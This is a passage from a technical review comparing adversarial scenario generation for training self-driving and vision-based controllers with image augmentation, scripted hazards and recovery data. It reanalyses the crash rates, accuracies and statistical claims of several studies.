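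Later work cast doubt on the estimate of regret. The antagonist is another learner, not a perfect solver, so if both learners have the same weakness, the gap between their scores is zero and the designer gets no reward for exposing it. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), Jiang, Dennis and colleagues obtained better transfer than PAIRED with a simpler scheme, which generated mazes by domain randomisation and trained only on those with high estimated regret.

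In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found that the scores commonly used to estimate regret did not track it, and that policies spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. They proposed selecting levels by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on that level. This score is highest when the policy succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds, so it needs no reference driver.

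### AlignADV: solvable attacks and predicted difficulty

Mei and colleagues' AlignADV combines a solvability check with a growing library. It builds on CAT's design, using the same type of forecasting network to propose 32 paths for the attacking vehicle. A rule-based expert that knows every vehicle's exact future movement then drives through the scene against each path. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route.

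These results provide the training data for preference tuning, a technique that Mei and colleagues borrowed from language models. Each training example pairs a solvable path τ_w with an unsolvable one τ_l from the same scene. If the expert fails against all 32 paths, the preferred path is one that lets it get further before the crash. The loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{G(\tau_w)}{G_0(\tau_w)}-\beta\log\frac{G(\tau_l)}{G_0(\tau_l)}\right)$$

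G is the probability that the tuned generator produces a path, G₀ is the probability before tuning, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the solvable path becomes more likely and the unsolvable one less likely. Before tuning, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With the team's setting of β = 0.05, the loss falls to 0.66 if the solvable path becomes twice as likely and the unsolvable one half as likely.

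Tuning raised the share of solvable paths from 96.05% to 99.87%, while the attacks stayed about as close and varied as before. The starting figure is surprisingly high for a system designed to fix unsolvable scenes, but it covers all candidate paths. Training uses only the candidate with the highest crash score, which is more likely than the others to be unsolvable. Mei and colleagues don't report the solvable share among these selected attacks. The counts (606 unsolvable paths before tuning and 20 after) are consistent with 32 candidates for each of the study's 480 scenes, so the check probably included scenes used to tune the generator.

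The expert is also an imperfect test of solvability. Because it has access to the attacker's future motion, it can brake before the attacker begins to swerve, so a scene may be solvable for the expert but not for a driver who has to react. The expert also responds to danger only by braking or accelerating along its lane, so any scene that can only be solved by steering around the attacker is rejected.

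The other half of AlignADV selects the training scenes. Every 25,000 simulation steps, a network predicts the current policy's chance of success in each library scene without running the policy there. One input, which Mei and colleagues call a behavioural fingerprint, lists the policy's steering and acceleration commands in 149 standard situations. The network also receives 20 moments from an earlier drive through the scene, with the action the current policy would take at each moment and an estimate of how well that action would turn out.

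The predictor was right about success or failure 73% of the time, and 88.5% of the time in the tenth of cases it rated most likely to fail. The best simple rule, based on the policy's own pessimistic estimate of its return, scored 65% and 80%. Removing the fingerprint lowered the predictor's scores only slightly, to 72.8% and 87.4%.

AlignADV draws scenes in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the predicted chance of success. The rule by Rutherford and colleagues would give quite different results for a library of three scenes:

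| Predicted success | Share of training with 1 − p | Share with p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 21% |

Weighting scenes by 1 − p makes the policy practise most on those it nearly always fails. That makes sense if those scenes are solvable, so the sampling rule depends on the solvability check. If the expert check wrongly passed an unsolvable scene, that scene would get the greatest weight.

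The share of episodes that use new attacks rises from zero at the start of training to 45% a quarter of the way through and 90% from the midpoint on. The library keeps only the five most recent attacks for each original scene, or at most 1,910 across the 382 training scenes. A million simulation steps at ten per second make at least 11,000 nine-second episodes. The second half of training alone therefore produces roughly 5,000 new attacks, which is more than the library can hold, so older attacks can be discarded.

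### AlignADV's results

Mei and colleagues tested the trained policies on 98 held-out scenes. The figures after the ± signs give the spread between repeated training runs:

| Training | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed logs | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 40.31% ± 1.49 |
| Unconstrained attacks (CAT) | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 35.77% ± 1.95 |
| Solvable attacks, random order | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 33.27% ± 1.34 |
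| Solvable attacks, fixed difficulty scores | 14.70% ± 2.32 | 35.50% ± 4.37 |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by past results | 14.85% ± 1.07 | 34.97% ± 1.85 |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted success | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 31.37% ± 3.51 |

The trend runs in the expected direction, but many of the ranges overlap. With 98 test scenes, one extra crash changes a run's rate by about one percentage point. Training on solvable attacks thus led to about one fewer crash per run in normal traffic than training on unconstrained attacks. The full method led to about three fewer crashes in normal traffic, and two fewer in adversarial traffic, than solvable attacks in random order. The difference between replayed logs and the full method is larger and more reliable, at 6.9 points in normal traffic and 8.9 in adversarial traffic.

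Choosing scenes by difficulty did not in itself help. In adversarial traffic, choosing them by fixed difficulty scores or by past results did slightly worse than random order. Only choosing them with the predictor did better than random order, and in adversarial traffic the ranges for the two overlap.

Mei and colleagues also reran CAT in the same simulator, on scenes from the same dataset, and found a much smaller benefit than Zhang and colleagues had. Compared with training on replayed logs, CAT reduced crashes by 2.7 points in normal traffic and 4.5 under attack, whereas the reductions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were 6.5 and 15.2 points. The scenes and test attacks may differ between the studies.

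Mei and colleagues also report that the full method reached a crash rate below 16% in 564,274 simulation steps, 40.6% fewer than CAT. That threshold is unfavourable to CAT, because CAT finished at 15.95% and so reached 16% only near the end of training. The step count also excludes the drives used to train the predictor, which came from policies saved during earlier training, and the expert's drives through the candidate attacks.

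The study compared two adversarial methods with each other and with a log-replay baseline, which added no extra data. No condition used randomised traffic, scripted hazards or any other hand-designed augmentation, so the results can't show whether the same effort put into random variation would have achieved as much.

### VILTA: attacks edited by a vision-language model

A forecasting network trained on ordinary traffic may rarely produce an unusual attack. *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model that accepts images and text, to edit another vehicle's path during training. The program selects the vehicle nearest to the test car and uses a fixed table to assign it a dangerous manoeuvre, such as sudden braking, a cut-in or a U-turn. A simple formula predicts the vehicle's normal path. Gemini receives a description of the scene, assesses the risk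 and edits the path so that the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre. Further steps smooth the new path and ensure that a real car could follow it.

VILTA does not calculate planning cost or look for the policy's own weaknesses. In that respect it resembles a scripted hazard whose details come from a language model. Editing existing paths worked better than asking Gemini to generate them from scratch. In 100 sampled cases, only the edited paths came closer to the test car than the normal ones.

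Chen and colleagues trained their policy on one map in the CARLA simulator and tested it on that map and two others. They compared it with CAT and with VLM-RL, which uses a vision-language model to calculate rewards but does not train on attacks. The averages over the three maps are:

| Policy | Crash rate, VILTA's attacks | Crash rate, normal traffic |
|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 48% | 25% |
| CAT | 57% | 29% |
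| VILTA | 34% | 21% |

The attacks in this test came from VILTA's own editor, so the test favours the policy trained against that editor. CAT's policy, which had trained against different attacks, crashed more often than VLM-RL's, which had trained against none. This suggests that training against one kind of attack may not prepare a policy for another, but the evidence is weak because CAT and VLM-RL also differ in other ways.

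The samples are also small. Chen and colleagues trained each policy three times, and the reported crash rates are consistent with ten test routes per run, so a single crash changes the rate for a map by about three percentage points. On its training map, VILTA had a crash rate under attack of 50%, with a spread of 10 points, compared with 57% for VLM-RL. Other safety measures are less favourable to VILTA. In normal traffic, its policy averaged 4.8 collisions per kilometre, compared with 1.6 for CAT's.

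### Forgetting normal driving and excessive caution

Training on dangerous scenarios can make ordinary driving worse. When Rempe and colleagues retuned a planner on STRIVE's scenarios, it became too aggressive in everyday traffic until they added separate settings for dangerous moments. In the CAT study, training on rule-based attacks made the policy too cautious, so it made too little progress. Crash rate alone would hide this problem, because driving very little also reduces crashes.

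One remedy is to keep the attacks realistic and solvable. In recorded traffic, CAT's policy raised route completion by ten percentage points over the policy trained on rule-based attacks. In the study by Mei and colleagues, switching from unconstrained to solvable attacks raised route completion from 75.7% to 77.8% in normal traffic and from 67.7% to 70.1% under attack. These gains are small, but crashes also fell, so the policies did not become safer just by driving more cautiously.

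Mixing normal scenes back into training is another remedy. Chen and colleagues varied the proportion and tested the results on the training map:

| Normal scenes per attack | Crash rate under attack | Crash rate, normal traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | 27% | 20% |
| 8 | 30% | 23% |
| 16 | 30% | 17% |

The policy trained on the most attacks did worst in both tests, including the one that consisted of attacks. Chen and colleagues prefer eight normal scenes per attack because that policy completed slightly more of its routes under attack, but three training runs are too few to show whether four, eight or sixteen is best. Their comparison with VLM-RL also showed no sign of forgetting. A cleaner test would train VILTA's own policy without attacks and compare it with the attack-trained version in normal traffic.

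The right proportion evidently depends on the system. AlignADV uses new attacks in 90% of episodes during the second half of training, and its policy still had the lowest crash rate in normal traffic. Its attacks are usually solvable and begin from recorded scenes, which may make them less disruptive.

Training on hard scenes doesn't always make a policy cautious. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) describes three policies that started identical and trained on different mixtures of traffic. In one test scene, the policy trained in the densest traffic accepted a narrow gap and crashed. Another avoided the conflict but left the road, and the third slowed early and got through. The mixtures differed in several respects, and the study does not attribute the outcome to any single difference.

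In *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Feng, Zhu and colleagues found that training on both crashes and near misses works better than training on crashes alone, according to University of Michigan Engineering. Near misses happen about a thousand times as often as crashes in simulation, and they are solvable by definition because the car avoided a crash.

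Their frequency matters because of what *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) calls the curse of rarity. Reinforcement learning estimates the best change to a policy by averaging over many episodes. An earlier version of that paper explains that if only a few episodes contain useful information, the estimate varies so much from batch to batch that it can mislead the training. For example, if one episode in 10,000 ends in a crash, a batch of 10,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no crashes, but would contain about 1,000 near misses. Crashes become rarer as the policy improves, which makes the problem worse and may be one reason why progress stalls.

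University of Michigan Engineering reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at the Mcity test site. It does not give the crash rates behind that figure or say how the comparison system was trained, so the result can't be compared with those of CAT or AlignADV. If the finding holds, a search that keeps only the scenes in which the planner crashes discards useful training data. That would be another reason to keep attacks that the real planner survived, as Seyam and colleagues did.

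## Comparison with standard image augmentation

Most standard image augmentation takes little computation. Darkening a picture by half, for example, takes one multiplication per pixel value. A training program can make a new altered copy each time it uses a picture, so the network rarely trains on the same version twice. The copies come from existing images, so nobody has to train a generative model first, and the network can't learn such a model's flaws. Changes of brightness, contrast and blur also keep the original label valid.

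Standard augmentation doesn't need a model of the controller, so an engineer can use the same altered images for a gentle controller and a sharp one. The images also don't go out of date when the planner improves, because they weren't designed around its faults. The drawback is that a person has to guess which changes matter, and many of the altered images will show the network something it already handles. Augmentation takes almost no computing, so an adversarial search has to produce results that are better by enough to justify the extra computing it needs.

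### Three experiments on unseen conditions

Agarwal and Chinchali compared the two approaches on their three tasks: the toy problem of planning a path on a flat map, the robot arm and the runway. They trained five models for each task. The first used only the original images. The next three also used additional images: more scenes of the same or a very similar kind for the second, altered copies of the originals for the augmentation model, and scenes from the search for the cost-driven model. The fifth used CURL, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. They ran everything with five random seeds so that the results would not depend on a single training run.

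| Task | Original examples | Added by augmentation | Added by the search | Unseen condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy planning | 7,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Larger, closer obstacles |
| Robot arm | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | Larger, closer boxes |
| Runway | 44,000 | not stated | not stated | Night |

The search had no advantage in quantity of data in the first two comparisons, since it added as many examples as augmentation in one task and half as many in the other. But it took far more computation. With ten rounds per scene, the toy search had to solve 100,000 control problems, while augmentation required none. The augmented copies were also a fixed set. Making new ones throughout training would have taken little computation and might have produced a stronger baseline.

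On unseen conditions, the cost-driven model did better than the augmentation model in all three tasks:

| Task | Test scenes | Improvement in planning cost | Improvement in waypoint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy planning | Unseen | 33.6% | 66.1% |
| Toy planning | Adversarial | 49.9% | 51.5% |
| Robot arm | Unseen | 29.1% | 37.1% |
| Robot arm | Adversarial | 36.2% | 32.8% |
| Runway | Unseen (night) | 36.2% | 89.2% |
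| Runway | Adversarial | 41.7% | 69.1% |

The adversarial test scenes came from running the same search on held-out images, so they favour the model trained on such scenes. The unseen conditions are the fairer test. On the original test data, CURL was the best of the five, and the cost-driven model did slightly worse than augmentation, CURL and extra data. On unseen conditions, CURL did no better than ordinary augmentation.

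In all three unseen tests, waypoint error fell by a larger percentage than planning cost, although the search had targeted cost. This is probably because the robot still has to move, so some cost would remain even with perfect waypoints. Suppose the augmentation model's cost at night is 100, of which 60 would remain with perfect waypoints. Cutting the squared error by 89% would then remove about 36 of the other 40, so total cost would fall by about 36%.

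The same model is therefore better on both measures. This leaves the argument for searching on planning cost untested, because the results don't separate errors that affect control from those that don't.

### Collisions in the toy task

For the toy task, Agarwal and Chinchali also counted the scenes in which the robot hit an obstacle. This is a useful check on the cost figures, which reward waypoints that need less movement. Each count is out of 2,200 scenes:

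| Training | Original scenes | Unseen scenes | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 389 | 585 | 1,058 |
| More scenes of the same kind | 314 | 552 | 1,044 |
| Image augmentation | 321 | 489 | 933 |
| Cost-driven search | 334 | 422 | 623 |

On unseen scenes, collisions fell from 489 with augmentation to 422 with the search, a reduction of 13.7%. Agarwal and Chinchali report 15.8% because they divide the difference by the smaller count. On adversarial scenes, the reduction is 33% rather than their 49%. They don't give a formula for the improvements in planning cost, but if they calculated those the same way, the true reductions on unseen conditions would be about 25% in the toy task, 23% for the arm and 27% on the runway.

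The benefit is modest by this measure. The cost-driven model hit an obstacle in 19% of the unseen scenes, compared with 22% for the augmentation model. If we treat each scene as an independent trial, that gap is about two and a half standard errors, so it probably isn't due to the chance selection of test scenes. The 13 extra collisions on the original scenes could easily be due to chance.

Results also vary by chance between training runs, since two runs on the same data produce different models. Agarwal and Chinchali report p-values below 0.0001 for the differences in planning cost, using a Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks instead of averages. Five training runs give only five pairs of results, for which the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.06, so the test must have used individual images as its data. It shows that the trained models differed consistently across thousands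 of images, but not how much the advantage would vary if someone trained them again.

### Night images in the decoder

The runway result shows the largest improvement on unseen conditions, but it is the hardest to interpret because the decoder had trained on night images. The search could draw on those images indirectly, while the augmentation model had no access to them.

Agarwal and Chinchali raise this objection themselves and reply that the arrangement matches a practical situation. They argue that a good graphics renderer can produce endless scenes, while a perception model can train on only a finite number. From the scenes the renderer can draw, their method picks those that would improve the model most. They had no differentiable renderer for the runway, so they trained a VAE on night images to make sure it could produce such images.

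The reply supports the narrower claim that a search may be a good way to choose night scenes if an engineer already has a renderer that can draw them. It does not support the stronger claim that the method prepares a robot for conditions of which nobody has any images. The engineer in this experiment could also have trained directly on night images, because the runway dataset contains 44,000 labelled ones for training. In practice, the night images might lack labels, which would make the search more attractive, since a VAE can learn from images alone. But then the augmentation should also have used those images, for instance by shifting the colours and brightness of daytime pictures to match them.

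A two-dimensional plot of the latent vectors has the same problem. The search's images lie close to the night images and the augmented ones lie far away, which Agarwal and Chinchali take as the reason their model did better at night. However, a decoder that has learned to generate night images makes similar images easy for the search to reach, so the plot can't show how much the search contributed. Running the search with a decoder trained only on afternoon images would separate the search's effect from the decoder's.

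The other two tasks may have the same problem. Agarwal and Chinchali say that only the runway decoder had this advantage, but they also say that they trained the VAE on all the datasets in all three domains. If those datasets included the unseen test conditions, the other decoders also learned from the larger obstacles.

The runway test also used still images, and no aircraft taxied at night, so the test can't rule out that the model simply learned to predict a position near the centre line when the image is dark.

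### Obstacles that blur and brightness cannot produce

In the toy and arm tasks, the unseen scenes contain larger and closer obstacles. Changing brightness, contrast or blur does not make an obstacle larger, so the augmentation model was never trained on anything like the test condition. The search could move and resize obstacles. These two results are therefore good evidence that training on changed layouts prepares a planner for other changed layouts, but weak evidence that a search is the way to produce the training layouts.

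A hand-written rule could have done this too. The toy scenes already come from a program that places ellipses of random size at random, and widening its range of sizes would take a few minutes. The exact location of each obstacle is known, so the conventional planner that supplied the original labels could have labelled the new scenes correctly. The search does have a real advantage, because an engineer who doesn't expect large obstacles might not think to widen the range, whereas the search crowded obstacles into the robot's path without any such instruction. Measuring that advantage would require an experiment that included random obstacle sizes.

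The labels also differ. An altered copy keeps the old path, while each scene with moved obstacles came with a new collision-free path from the conventional planner, so the cost-driven model had more expert examples to imitate. Another model provides a partial check on whether this matters. It was trained with 10,000 extra scenes of the original kind, with new paths from the same planner, and still had 552 collisions on unseen scenes, more than the augmentation model's 489. New paths alone evidently don't explain the improvement, and the kind of layout seems to matter more.

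Four further comparisons would show where the benefit comes from:

| Missing comparison | Claim that remains untested |
|---|---|
| A search for the largest waypoint error with the same decoder | That planning cost is a better objective than prediction error |
| Random changes to the latent vector with the same decoder | That the search adds something to the generator |
| Random obstacle sizes and positions | That the search beats a sensible hand-written rule |
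| A decoder that has never seen the test condition | That the method prepares a robot for truly new conditions |

Testing random changes would have taken little extra computation, because the search begins by multiplying the latent vector by a random matrix, and stopping after that first round gives a set of random scenes from the same decoder. Searching for scenes with high error would have taken less computation than searching for scenes with high planning cost, since it doesn't involve solving a control problem. Without these two comparisons, the method's better results over simple image changes might be due to the decoder, the search, the cost objective or, in some cases, new labels.

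The augmentation on the runway may also have been a weak opponent, if crops and rotations left some of its labels wrong.

### Choosing the worst corruption or a random one

Researchers who study learned steering have come closer to isolating the effect of the search, because they let the search and the augmentation draw on the same set of image changes. In 2021, Shen, Zheng and colleagues, in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, trained networks to turn one picture from a car's front camera into a steering angle. They altered the pictures in nine ways: blur, noise, lens distortion, and changes to red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. For the colour changes they used a simple mixture:

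$$v' = \alpha\, b + (1-\alpha)\,v$$

Here v is a pixel's original value, b is the limit the change pushes it towards, and α is the strength of the change. For example, with b = 255 and α = 0.2, a value of 100 becomes 131.

For each kind of change, Shen and colleagues prepared several strengths. They spaced these by their effect on the network, with more of them where accuracy fell quickly. Steering turned out to be most sensitive to brightness and least sensitive to blur and noise, which is useful for anyone who designs augmentation by hand. Training then proceeds in rounds:

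1. Test the current network on every strength of every change.
2. For each of the nine changes, pick the strength that gives the lowest accuracy.
3. Train on the nine chosen sets together with the original pictures.
4. Return to step 1, and after the last round fine-tune on the original pictures alone.

This method runs an adversarial search over a small set of options, and its objective is prediction accuracy rather than planning cost. The score averages accuracy over six error tolerances from 1.5 to 75. If the tolerances are in degrees, a steering error of 5 degrees falls within four of them and scores 67%.

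The comparison with plain augmentation, which trains on every strength of every change, used a public driving dataset called SullyChen. The figures are average gains in accuracy, in percentage points, over a network trained on the original pictures only. The unseen corruptions include simulated snow, frost, fog and motion blur:

| Training | Original pictures | Combined changes | Unseen corruptions |
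|---|---|---|---|
| Plain augmentation | −0.4 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| MaxUp | −7.8 | 16.0 | 5.5 |
| Worst strength of each change | 0.9 | 17.7 | 9.1 |
| The same, with a frequency branch | 2.1 | 22.1 | 13.8 |

The full method beats plain augmentation by 5.9 points on unseen corruptions, but 4.8 of those appear only with the frequency branch, an extra part of the network that analyses the picture's fine and coarse patterns separately. Picking the worst augmentation strengths accounts for at most 1.1 points, and some of that may come from the final fine-tuning. Picking the worst strengths seems more valuable when several known changes occur at once, where the method beats plain augmentation by 5.8 points without the frequency branch.

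The MaxUp result is also evidence against the simplest form of worst-case training. MaxUp makes several altered copies of each picture and trains only on the one that the network handles worst. In this test, it reduced accuracy on the original pictures by nearly 8 points and helped least on unseen corruptions. Shen and colleagues suggest that taking a single worst case reduces variety, whereas their method keeps one from each kind of change.

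The adversarial method does train faster. Its average over the four kinds of test was better after 2,500 seconds of training than the other methods' averages after 25,000. An engineer with little time might prefer it for that reason alone.

A year later, random changes did better than this search. *AutoJoin* (Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues, 2022) used the same kinds of change but drew their strengths at random from a continuous range. Training starts with unaltered pictures, and the top of the range rises by a tenth of its maximum after each pass through the data in which the network improves. The program rotates through all the kinds of change without searching for the network's weak points. AutoJoin also attaches a decoder that learns to restore the original picture, which encourages the network to ignore the corruption. Yu Shen, first author of the earlier method, also co-wrote *AutoJoin*,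 which makes an unfair rerun of the earlier method less likely.

On the SullyChen pictures, the accuracies were:

| Training | Original pictures | Combined changes | Unseen corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures only | 86.2% | 38.5% | 67.4% |
| Worst strengths (Shen and colleagues) | 87.4% | 53.7% | 78.5% |
| Random strengths, no decoder | 88.3% | 63.0% | 81.1% |
| Random strengths with decoder | 89.5% | 64.7% | 81.9% |
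| Fixed strengths with decoder | 86.4% | 62.0% | 78.5% |

Without the decoder, random strengths beat the search by 2.6 points on unseen corruptions and by 9.2 points on combined changes. For the last row, Villarreal and colleagues returned to the earlier method's fixed strengths and no longer guaranteed that every kind of change would appear. Accuracy on unseen corruptions fell to the earlier method's level, even with the decoder. This helps explain why random strengths did better than the search, since variety seems to have mattered more than difficulty.

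AutoJoin also raises the strength gradually and splits each colour change into a lighter and a darker version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between searching and choosing at random. The advantage depends on the data. With Waymo's images and a larger network, random strengths with the decoder led by only 0.2 points on unseen corruptions and were 2.9 points behind on combined changes. MaxUp did worse than AugMix, which layers random changes, on SullyChen's unseen corruptions, but beat it by 5 points on a dataset from Audi.

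The random method, AutoJoin, was also much faster. With one large network and a dataset from Honda, each pass through the data took 131 seconds, compared with 785 for Shen and colleagues' method. AutoJoin also improved resistance to attacks not used in its training. Villarreal and colleagues altered Audi's pictures with the fast gradient sign method, aimed at a network trained on unaltered pictures. At the strongest setting, AutoJoin's accuracy was 81%, compared with 77% for Shen and colleagues' method and 50% for ordinary training.

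Both studies scored steering angles on still images, so they don't show whether a search on planning cost would have done better than one on accuracy. They do suggest that choosing the worst cases adds little when the search and the augmentation can produce the same images. Agarwal and Chinchali found a much clearer advantage when the search could produce images that augmentation could not. The difference between the studies may therefore come more from the decoder than from the search. Random changes to the latent vector would have tested this.

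### Retraining on images that lead off the runway

Another way to choose training images is to find which ones lead to failure. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, looked for every state from which the simulated Cessna would leave the runway when a neural network estimates its position. A state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its distance along the runway and its heading. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centre line.

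Simulating a run from every state would take a long time, because each run needs a new image at every moment. Chakraborty and Bansal instead drew one image for each point of a grid, with 101 values of each quantity and about a million states in all. They ran the network and the controller once on each image and stored the steering command. The rest of the calculation needs no images. It gives each state x a value V, the smallest safety margin on the path that starts there:

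$$V(x)=\min_{\tau}\;\ell(x_\tau),\qquad \ell = 10-|p|$$

Here x_τ is the state at a later time τ, p is the distance from the centre line, and ℓ is the margin to the edge of the runway. Suppose the aircraft drifts from 8.5 metres off the centre line to 9.4 and then to 10.3, so that its margins are 1.5, 0.6 and −0.3. The values are computed backwards from the last state, which has a value of −0.3. The second state's value is the smaller of its own margin, 0.6, and the last state's value, so it is also −0.3. The first state's value is −0.3 for the same reason. All three states are unsafe, although only the last is off the runway. These values can be reused for any other path that enters one of these states.

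Finding the set of unsafe states, called the backward reachable tube, took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days to simulate a run from every grid state. This comparison favours the method, since few engineers would simulate every state. Random simulation needed an average of 145 runs, or about 15 minutes, to find one particularly rare failure. However, the tube shows how many other states fail for the same reason, which a single failed run doesn't.

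The rare failure happened in the morning, when the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centre line. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied correctly. It also taxied correctly from the same state at night, when the marking was too dark to mislead the network. From other states near the left edge, the aircraft failed at night but not in the morning, because the network couldn't detect the centre line in the dark. An engineer who added darkened images on the assumption that night is harder would not have been looking for the morning failure.

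Chakraborty and Bansal left retraining for future work. Two years later, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) extended the search to three times of day, two kinds of cloud cover and five runways. It replaced the grid calculation with a neural network that learns the value of each state, then used the results to retrain the perception network.

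They also tested whether large prediction errors would have identified the same states, by marking every image on which the error exceeded a threshold. The match was poor, and changing the threshold didn't fix it. The aircraft recovered and stayed on the runway from some states with large errors, but gradually went off it from others with small errors. This supports the premise that prediction error and harm to control can differ, with closed-loop evidence that Agarwal and Chinchali's runway test did not provide.

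Chakraborty and colleagues retrained the network on images from unsafe states on one runway, in clear weather in the morning and at night. They labelled each image with the aircraft's true position and heading, which the simulator supplies. This avoids the uncertain labels of a decoder that redraws the whole scene. Solvability is also less of a concern. If an aircraft is at the runway's edge and pointing outwards, steering may not save it, but the network can still learn to judge position from the image and its label.

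They then added these images to the original training set, repeating them often enough to influence the network, and continued training with the same settings as before. Overall, the volume of unsafe states shrank by 20%. On a different runway, the prediction error fell by 10% over 125 random runs. The 20% may understate the benefit, because some unsafe states would remain even with perfect perception. If those made up a quarter of the original unsafe volume, retraining would have removed 27% of the failures that better perception could prevent.

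The same paper also reports a larger figure, a 42% reduction in unsafe states. That reduction comes from a separate detector that warns of likely failures during taxiing and a fallback controller that slows the aircraft down, not from retraining.

Chakraborty and colleagues did not compare the retraining with image augmentation, or with adding the same number of images from randomly chosen states. Some of the improvement may come from more training on correctly labelled morning and night pictures, whichever states they show. Random variation can be a strong baseline in this task, as Fremont and colleagues found when they retrained a different taxiing network.

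Retraining also made the aircraft less safe from some starting states on the second runway, though safer from others. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the decline to the network forgetting part of what it had learned. The retrained network still failed where another runway merged from the right, a feature that did not appear in the added images.

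## Comparison with scripted scenarios, recovery data and randomisation

Scripted hazards and random traffic can put another car in the vehicle's path, which changing the brightness of a picture can't do. Recovery data can put the vehicle itself in the wrong place. All three are therefore stronger alternatives to a search for dangerous traffic than brightness changes are. In October 2026, Seyam and colleagues compared their search with recovery data and scripted hazards. They trained SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive on 50 extra scenes from each source and measured how often the planners crashed in closed loop.

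### Fifty scenes from each source

The team also included a third source made with Challenger, a generator that steers another vehicle close to the test car's recorded path without reference to any planner. They labelled these untargeted attacks with the recorded path, which doesn't react to the attacker. They generated the targeted attacks with their own search against the planner they were training, and labelled each with a solved escape path.

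Everything else stayed the same. The same video generator, MagicDriveV2, produced all the scenes. The team repeated each set of 50 scenes eight times and mixed it with ordinary nuScenes driving, so the extra scenes made up about 13.6% of the training samples. They kept each planner's perception fixed, trained only layers in its planning head, and did each training run three times with different random seeds.

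They tested the planners on NeuroNCAP, which puts a planner on a collision course with a vehicle that is stationary, oncoming or approaching from the side. The training data contains none of the test scenes, although both sets of scenes derive from nuScenes recordings. The simulator was also new to the planners, because NeuroNCAP renders its images from a reconstruction of recorded streets rather than generating them with MagicDriveV2.

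| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive, collision rate | DiffusionDrive, collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery data | 23.8% ± 2.5 | 34.7% ± 3.7 |
| Scripted hazards | 17.9% ± 1.0 | 34.3% ± 1.5 |
| Untargeted attacks | 19.1% ± 0.9 | 38.8% ± 4.5 |
| Targeted attacks | 12.2% ± 0.8 | 19.2% ± 4.6 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over the three runs. Targeted attacks gave the lowest collision rate for both planners. The rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than with scripted hazards for SparseDrive and 15.1 points lower for DiffusionDrive, and each gap is more than five times its standard error. On nuScenes recordings of ordinary driving, both planners' collision rates fell slightly, and their position errors rose by at most 0.06 metres.

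NeuroNCAP is a hard test for recovery data, because every test scene contains another vehicle on a collision course, while the recovery scenes contain no attacker. Recovery data should help most when a planner has drifted from its path, which this benchmark isn't designed to test.

The four sources supplied equal numbers of scenes but required different amounts of effort. The targeted search used about 30 GPU hours, enough to render another 21 scripted scenes. Those extra scenes probably would not close a gap of 15 points, but they might narrow the gap for SparseDrive.

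NeuroNCAP also gives each type of scenario a score of up to 5, which helps to locate the advantage:

| Planner and extra scenes | Stationary | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, scripted | 4.84 | 4.13 | 4.14 |
| SparseDrive, untargeted | 4.84 | 4.28 | 3.71 |
| SparseDrive, targeted | 5.00 | 4.01 | 4.91 |
| DiffusionDrive, scripted | 4.88 | 3.30 | 3.10 |
| DiffusionDrive, untargeted | 4.76 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
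| DiffusionDrive, targeted | 4.97 | 3.86 | 4.35 |

For SparseDrive, nearly all of the advantage of targeted scenes over scripted hazards comes from side collisions, and the scripts contained no vehicles coming from the side. In head-on scenarios, training on scripted or untargeted scenes worked better than training on targeted ones. An engineer who had seen how often SparseDrive hit vehicles coming from the side could have scripted such scenes, which might have removed much of the difference.

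The DiffusionDrive results are harder to explain this way. Targeted scenes also did better than scripts in head-on scenarios, even though the scripts included oncoming vehicles and the targeted set had hardly any head-on attacks. However, the two sets had different labels, which may explain part of the gap.

### Labels and targeting

The labels for the scripted hazards came from a program called CEM-Diffusion, which starts with paths from a model of human driving and refines them. Seyam and colleagues retrained DiffusionDrive on the same scripted scenes with two other labels. One always applied the brakes as hard as possible. The other was the solved escape from their own method. They also trained each planner on the scenes aimed at the other. For DiffusionDrive, the results were:

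| Scenes | Label | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.5% |
| Scripted | CEM-Diffusion | 34.3% |
| Scripted | Always brake | 33.1% |
| Scripted | Solved escape | 30.8% |
| Aimed at SparseDrive | Solved escape | 30.8% |
| Aimed at DiffusionDrive | Solved escape | 19.2% |

Better labels account for 3.5 of the 15.1 points between the scripted and targeted results, and the scenes account for the other 11.6. The 3.5-point figure is uncertain, because the study gives no spread for the runs with alternative labels, and even the crude braking label came within 2.3 points of the solved escape.

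Scenes aimed at SparseDrive helped DiffusionDrive no more than scripts with the same kind of label. These scenes came from a search and were more varied than those aimed at DiffusionDrive, so neither search nor variety was enough to beat the scripts.

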